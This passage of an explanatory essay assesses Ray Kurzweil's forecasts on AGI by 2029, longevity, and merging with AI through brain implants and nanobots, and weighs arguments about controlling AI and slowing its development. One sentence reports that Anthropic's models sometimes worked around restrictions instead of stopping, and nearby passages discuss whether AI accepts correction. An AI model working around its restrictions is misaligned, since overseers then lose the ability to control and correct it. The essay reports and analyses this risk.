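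AI is further behind on ordinary paid work but improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and the next best models about 21 percent. Human level on this index is below 100 percent, because a second professional wouldn't always match the first, but a system that falls short on more than half of such projects still doesn't match people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

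The best models also still make mistakes that people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

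Kurzweil seems to see a similar gap. He was due back at MIT on 4 May 2026 for a five-hour conversation with his business partner Peter Diamandis, according to Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. In what appears to be the podcast of that session, he kept to 2029 and named an understanding of the physical world and robotics as the missing pieces. The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable, so the remark about missing pieces may be someone else's. The Remote Labor Index can't settle whether AI has these abilities, since it covers only work done on a computer. If human-level AI has to include the skills of a nurse or a plumber, the 2029 forecast is much harder to meet.

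### Expert forecasts then and now

In 2018 Kurzweil's date was far earlier than most researchers'. Grace and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. When Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the same question in 2023, the date was 2047. The surveys used a stricter standard than Kurzweil's, since it covers physical work and cost, and even the later survey came before most of the progress described above. But the surveys are better evidence than Kurzweil's memories of conferences, which vary. The Stanford experts' "hundreds of years" became 100 years in an account of his interview with TWiT, a podcast network.

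Public forecasts are now close to Kurzweil's date. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 their combined estimate gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. That month, the central estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

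Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less confident. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent in July 2025, and two similar markets stood at 52 and 55 percent that November. The first market pays out for Kurzweil only if Long Now announces that he has won, so its traders also had to allow for delays and disputes. All these figures are at least about a year old, and AI has advanced a lot since. They are also forecasts about the Turing test, which Kurzweil no longer treats as the main measure.

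### From imitation to expertise

In 2022, Kurzweil still predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029. He now describes AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them. According to a summary published by the Lifeboat Foundation, he considers the Turing test an inadequate measure of AGI.

The new definition is harder to meet because no human is an expert in thousands of fields, but easier in that the machine no longer has to pass as human. Under the bet's rules, an AI that knew all of medicine and law would have to hide that knowledge. The change also fits Kurzweil's 2002 prediction that a machine able to pass the test would go straight past human level by combining human understanding with a computer's speed and memory. He now uses that later stage as the definition.

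It doesn't look like an attempt to make the forecast easier, since Kurzweil could have cited Jones and Bergen's results and declared success. Others have done so on weaker grounds. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.' But no one can agree*, pointed out that AGI has no accepted definition. Kurzweil was more cautious, saying in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* that "we really won't be convinced in 2026" and that everyone would accept it by 2029.

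The newer definition is less precise than the bet. The bet has judges, a deadline and a pass mark, but nobody has specified which thousands of fields count under the newer definition, how good an expert has to be or who decides. General acceptance that AGI has arrived is a poor substitute for these criteria, because products and publicity may be what persuades people. If Kurzweil wins the bet, his 1999 forecast will have come true in the form he gave it. If he loses but claims success under the newer definition, he will be claiming success for a different forecast.

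### Longevity escape velocity

The 2018 lecture itself gave a date for its longevity forecast, "about a decade" from January 2018, or about 2028. In October 2025, MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reported that Kurzweil expected people to get back a full year for each year they live by "roughly 2032", starting with those most diligent about their health. Nearly eight years after the lecture, the goal was still about seven years away. He repeated the 2032 date in 2026.

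Demographers can test this against the remaining life expectancy of people at a fixed age. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect to live roughly 18 more years in 2000 and just under 20 more in 2024, a gain of less than a tenth of a year per year. Someone who survives from 65 to 66 loses only about 0.7 years of remaining life expectancy, because the average at 65 includes people who die before 66. Holding a person's remaining life expectancy steady therefore takes a little less than Kurzweil's full year, but the recent rate would still have to rise about eightfold.

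The recent trend in the longest-lived countries runs against Kurzweil's forecast of much longer lives. Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years over the 20th century, or 0.3 years per year, largely because fewer people died young. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed since 1990. Most people there now survive to old age, so saving more young lives adds little to the average, and further gains require old people to live longer. The researchers concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

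Defenders of radical life extension can reply that past trends are irrelevant, because doctors have treated diseases one at a time and left ageing itself alone. Olshansky and colleagues partly agree, since their conclusion holds "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". The disagreement is therefore about whether and when treatments that do this will arrive. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) describes attempts to restore damaged cells through partial reprogramming and drugs aimed at the mechanisms of ageing. Most are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, and many target a particular disease rather than ageing in general.

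That leaves very little time, because a treatment has to pass through years of human trials and then reach many patients before it changes death rates. One that transformed survival by 2032 would probably need to be in large trials already. Kurzweil argues that AI will scan millions of possible drugs and that simulated "digital trials" will replace human ones. But he had told the MIT class that biology lacked a good enough simulation. A simulated trial of an ageing drug would have to predict its effects on a whole human body over decades, and researchers could confirm those predictions only by following real people for a long time.

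## Would merging with AI keep people safe?

Merging with AI probably wouldn't keep people safe, and by Kurzweil's own dates it would come too late. He expects machines to match people in 2029 but doesn't expect brains to connect directly to the cloud until the 2030s, so people would live alongside more capable machines for years before they could merge with them. As of late 2026, brain-computer interfaces are still experimental medical devices, and the molecule-sized robots he forecasts for the next decade don't exist.

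### The case for merging

In *Future of Intelligence*, Kurzweil responded to films in which an AI fights "a brave band of humans" for control by arguing that people will merge with AI. He considered AI part of humanity because people build it to extend their own reach, just as they once made tools to get fruit from high branches. He added that the world has three billion AIs in the form of smartphones, soon to be six billion, rather than one or two. He expected these devices to move from pockets into bodies and brains, so he saw no separate machine side for humans to fight.

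The first point is about where AI comes from, which doesn't determine how it will behave. People also built nuclear weapons, which Kurzweil called the first human-made existential risk.

Kurzweil is probably right that cheap devices will spread the benefits of AI widely, but billions of people can use AI on their phones without having any say in what it does. A phone running a chatbot usually sends the question to a data centre and displays the answer. Kurzweil described this himself at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, when he said a phone multiplies its power a millionfold by connecting to computers in the cloud. A few companies hold the most capable models and can change or withdraw them at will.

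### Is a phone already a merger?

Kurzweil told the class that whether a device sits outside or inside the body is "not a really important distinction". If so, people with phones have already merged with AI, and no future event could prove the forecast wrong. Merging would also give them no new protection.

He has since treated the distinction as important. In an October 2024 conversation with Peter Diamandis, he complained that looking something up takes five or ten seconds and that a language model "seems like it's somebody else". In September 2026 he described phones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

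Kurzweil gave a testable version of this forecast in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona. He said that by the 2030s, people won't know whether an answer that comes to mind came from their own brain or from AI. That would require a link between the brain and AI that carries information both ways, works fast enough to feel like thinking, and is safe enough for healthy people to want.

### Brain implants in 2026

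Existing implants help people who have lost the use of their limbs or voice. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought. Vance's *The Merge* describes Musk's hope that such devices will eventually join humans and machines. Neuralink announced 21 trial participants in January 2026, so Oreskovic's count of roughly a dozen recipients that September seems out of date.

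Other companies are also making progress. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to speak in real time, choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren on the phone. She was the first participant in an early feasibility study, which tests a device on a few people. A stroke patient with an implant from the German company CorTec has controlled a computer by thought, using the same hardware that stimulates the brain to aid recovery. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the most advanced companies are now moving towards pivotal trials, the larger studies that regulators require for approval.

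These devices are still no faster than hands and voices. By Neuralink's measure, Arbaugh's cursor control reached 8 bits per second in 2024, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported an implant that turned attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Such devices help paralysed people enormously but would not make a healthy person any faster. They also mostly carry signals out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's forecast depends on sending answers into it. Devices that send signals in, such as cochlear implants for deaf people, produce sensations rather than thoughts.

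Kurzweil's theory gives a rough idea of how far brain implants still have to go. He counts 300 million modules in the neocortex, and Neuralink's first implant has 1,024 electrodes. One electrode per module would take about 300,000 times as many electrodes, or 18 doublings. To reach that number by the end of 2039, the electrode count would have to double about every nine months. In 2011, the neuroscientists Stevenson and Kording examined five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years.

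Kurzweil could reply that a link needs to reach only the top of the hierarchy, where there are far fewer modules. That would make the engineering easier, but neuroscientists would have to find those modules and learn how they represent ideas.

### Robots in the capillaries

In October 2025, Kurzweil told an MIT audience that in the 2030s "robots the size of molecules" would enter the brain through the capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to the cloud. MIT News reported that he compared the result to having a phone in the brain. In 2017, when a questioner placed the connection in 2030, he said it wouldn't come until 2035.

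The closest thing medicine has to such robots is much simpler. A month after the 2018 lecture, researchers in China and Arizona described a sheet of folded DNA that travelled through the blood of mice, opened at a tumour and released a clotting agent. It responded to a chemical signal but couldn't record from a neuron or transmit data. Nobody has shown how a device that small could power itself, pick up a neuron's activity and transmit it through the skull.

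Subsense, a Californian startup, is trying something less ambitious. It plans to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through a nasal spray, then use magnetic coils in a cap to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The particles would contain no computer or transmitter. Subsense has raised $27 million and is running experiments on mice. The cap it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up.

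Kurzweil joined the company that month as an adviser, so he now has a professional interest in the idea, but he has supported it for much longer. Subsense (2026) quoted him as writing in 2003 that nanobots would be "a significant improvement" on surgically installed implants.

Neuralink took almost eight years to go from its founding to its first human patient, and nearly three years later its implant is still in trials. A nanoparticle interface now being tested in mice could plausibly reach some patients in the 2030s. It is much less likely that millions of healthy people will be using such a link to think by then. The link would have to meet a far higher safety standard, because healthy users have much less to gain from taking the risk.

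### What would multiply a millionfold?

Kurzweil told the same MIT audience that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will "expand a millionfold". A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would mean one every 11 months or so in the 19 years from the end of 2026. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, it will grow only about 2,300-fold by then and won't grow a millionfold until about 2060. To make up the difference by 2045, a person would need to spend hundreds of times as much on hardware.

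A millionfold increase in computation wouldn't necessarily make anyone a million times as intelligent. No accepted scale of intelligence has the zero point and equal steps that "a million times" requires. In Kurzweil's model, if each level of the hierarchy has a tenth as many modules as the one below, a million times as many modules adds only six levels. Those levels might change thinking profoundly, since he credits a smaller addition with producing language and music, but the model provides no way to express that change as a multiple of intelligence.

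The figure has also changed. In *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, an older interview in Time, he predicted a billionfold gain by the 2040s. In 2022 he predicted "many millions fold". A billion is a thousand times a million, yet the date has hardly moved, which suggests that he uses the number to mean "more than anyone can imagine" and didn't calculate it. Kurzweil said something close to this in 2024, when he explained that the singularity is a metaphor from physics. People today can't see what life will be like after 2045, just as an outside observer can't see into a black hole.

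### The years before the merger

Diamandis had asked why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI matches people in 2029. Kurzweil answered that the singularity comes when people can themselves do everything AI can do, which requires merging with it. He did not count machines surpassing people as the singularity. He also rejected the idea of an almost instant intelligence explosion.

On Kurzweil's timeline, human-level AI arrives about six years before the first direct links to the cloud and 16 years before the full merger, so something else would have to keep people safe in the meantime. That gap shrinks only if interfaces arrive sooner or AI arrives later, which gives anyone who relies on merging for safety a reason to want AI to slow down.

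Even after merging with AI, people might not be in control. If added machinery increased a person's intelligence a millionfold, the original brain would do only a tiny part of the thinking, and Kurzweil doesn't explain how its values would govern the rest. A company or government that ran the cloud part of someone's mind would have more influence over that person than any phone maker has now. Merged people could also fight one another. Kurzweil acknowledged in Barcelona that superpowers could use AI to control people.

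The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic objection. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her argument that after enough changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves may end their lives without realizing it. In the same article, Kurzweil defines humans as the species that expands how it thinks. That answers the worry that a merged person would no longer be human, but not Schneider's worry that they would no longer be the same person. His position is more plausible if the change is gradual, since people already survive large changes in their brains between childhood and old age. It is much less clear that someone would survive a millionfold change over a decade or two.

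Kurzweil's claim that new jobs will replace old ones has the same timing problem. Past machines took over some tasks and left people free to do others, but a human-level AI could do the new jobs too, unless people had merged with it first. The employment evidence so far is mixed. Stanford economists found in August 2025 that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. Two months later, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both studies came before AI's large gains in 2026. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin considers it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected than that it will take over the economy. Kurzweil's figures for 1900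 to 2015 show that economies can replace most of their jobs over a century, but they are little evidence of what would happen if the change took ten years.

### An AI on your side

Kurzweil's advice for the years before a merger was partly political. He said in the lecture that the best way to secure a democratic future is to practise democratic ideals now, because the singularity will grow out of present society. This could reduce the risk that people misuse AI, but it does much less to reduce the risk that an AI acts against its makers' wishes.

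Kurzweil conceded that an AI much smarter than people and bent on destroying them might be impossible to restrain, since intelligence is "inherently not controllable". He said the best approach is to avoid that situation, and the next best is to find another AI that will take your side.

The second suggestion depends on having a capable AI that people can trust, and Kurzweil had just said that no subroutine can guarantee one. Several AIs could still be safer than one if they fail in different ways, because one might catch another's mistakes. But a few companies train the leading models using similar methods and data, so the models may share faults. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved the problem because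 their model "is a nice guy".

Kurzweil has sounded more confident since the lecture. When the Barcelona moderator asked whether people would lose control of AI, he replied that chatbots were making fewer factual errors and that new problems bring more powerful ways to solve them. Fewer errors make a system more useful but don't show that it will accept correction. At MIT in October 2025 he said the threats were real but that "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks". He didn't explain how this fits with his earlier view that intelligence can't be controlled.

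### The Asilomar precedent

Kurzweil's main example of successful control was biotechnology. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For some experiments these included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

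In 2017 Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that abuse of biotechnology had not harmed anyone. He repeated the claim at MIT two months later, then corrected himself, recalling a boy who had died in a gene therapy trial "about 12 years ago". He almost certainly meant Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999, more than 18 years before the lecture.

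Kurzweil also said the authorities had cancelled all gene therapy research for several years. Regulators halted the university's trials, but others continued. In April 2000 a French team reported the first clear success, in children born without working immune systems. Some of those children later developed leukaemia caused by the treatment, and one died.

He added that a student could write a thesis showing that the delay had killed 300,000 people. He gave no source, and the number looks far too high. The United States didn't approve its first gene therapies until 2017, and those treated small groups of patients, so it's hard to see which treatments would have saved so many lives in the early 2000s. But he's right that deaths caused by delay are easier to overlook than deaths in a dangerous trial, because people who die waiting for a treatment usually aren't identified in the news.

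The best case for the Asilomar analogy is that scientists acted before anyone was hurt. They paused specific experiments, worked out safeguards, then resumed the research and loosened the rules as evidence came in. The field then flourished. AI developers could do the same by tying each increase in capability to particular tests and safeguards.

But biologists in 1975 had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money, which gave the NIH a way to enforce its rules. Companies had almost no products to protect. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria, a technical safeguard of the kind Kurzweil says AI lacks, and bacteria don't look for ways around the rules of an experiment. The good safety record may partly mean that the early experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, which would make it weak evidence that the guidelines worked.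 The guidelines also didn't control secret state programmes. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, although the bacteria weren't genetically engineered.

### Should AI development slow down?

Asilomar began with a pause in research, but Kurzweil opposed slowing AI. He said in 2017 that banning or slowing the technology was "really not the right approach" and that society should guide it instead. He argued that people have a moral duty to continue developing AI because so much poverty and disease remain. He also expected "difficult episodes", and cited the 50 million deaths of the Second World War as an example of destruction that technology can make worse.

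By September 2026, several people building AI disagreed with Kurzweil about the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe speed (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). According to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. OpenAI's chief scientist also wanted development to slow (Cawley, 2026, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*). Altman said that safety rather than business pressure must set his company's speed (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*). These leaders have commercial interests, but they were asking for limits on their own products. They also treated a slower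 pace as a way of guiding AI, whereas Kurzweil had presented slowing and guiding as alternatives.

Kurzweil doesn't address their proposal in his most recent comments. At MIT in 2025, he repeated that there is a moral imperative to realize the promise of new technologies while controlling the danger. In Fortune's November 2026 article, he spoke of humanity's drive towards "greater frontiers" and said nothing about speed.

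His argument about the harm of delaying AI is still serious, but its strength depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of more than 8 billion. For a rough calculation, suppose that a one-year delay caused all of those deaths, which is the most extreme assumption possible. The delay would still save more people than it killed, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Counting future generations would make that threshold much lower.

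In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. For someone who agrees, a year's delay would be justified even if it reduced that risk only slightly. Someone who thinks the entire risk is below half a percent could reasonably side with Kurzweil, at least if only people alive today count. Nobody can calculate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and the reduction might be very small if the year went unused.

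Enforcement is another difficulty. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs another brain-interface company, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary limit on the largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites the longer a limit lasted.
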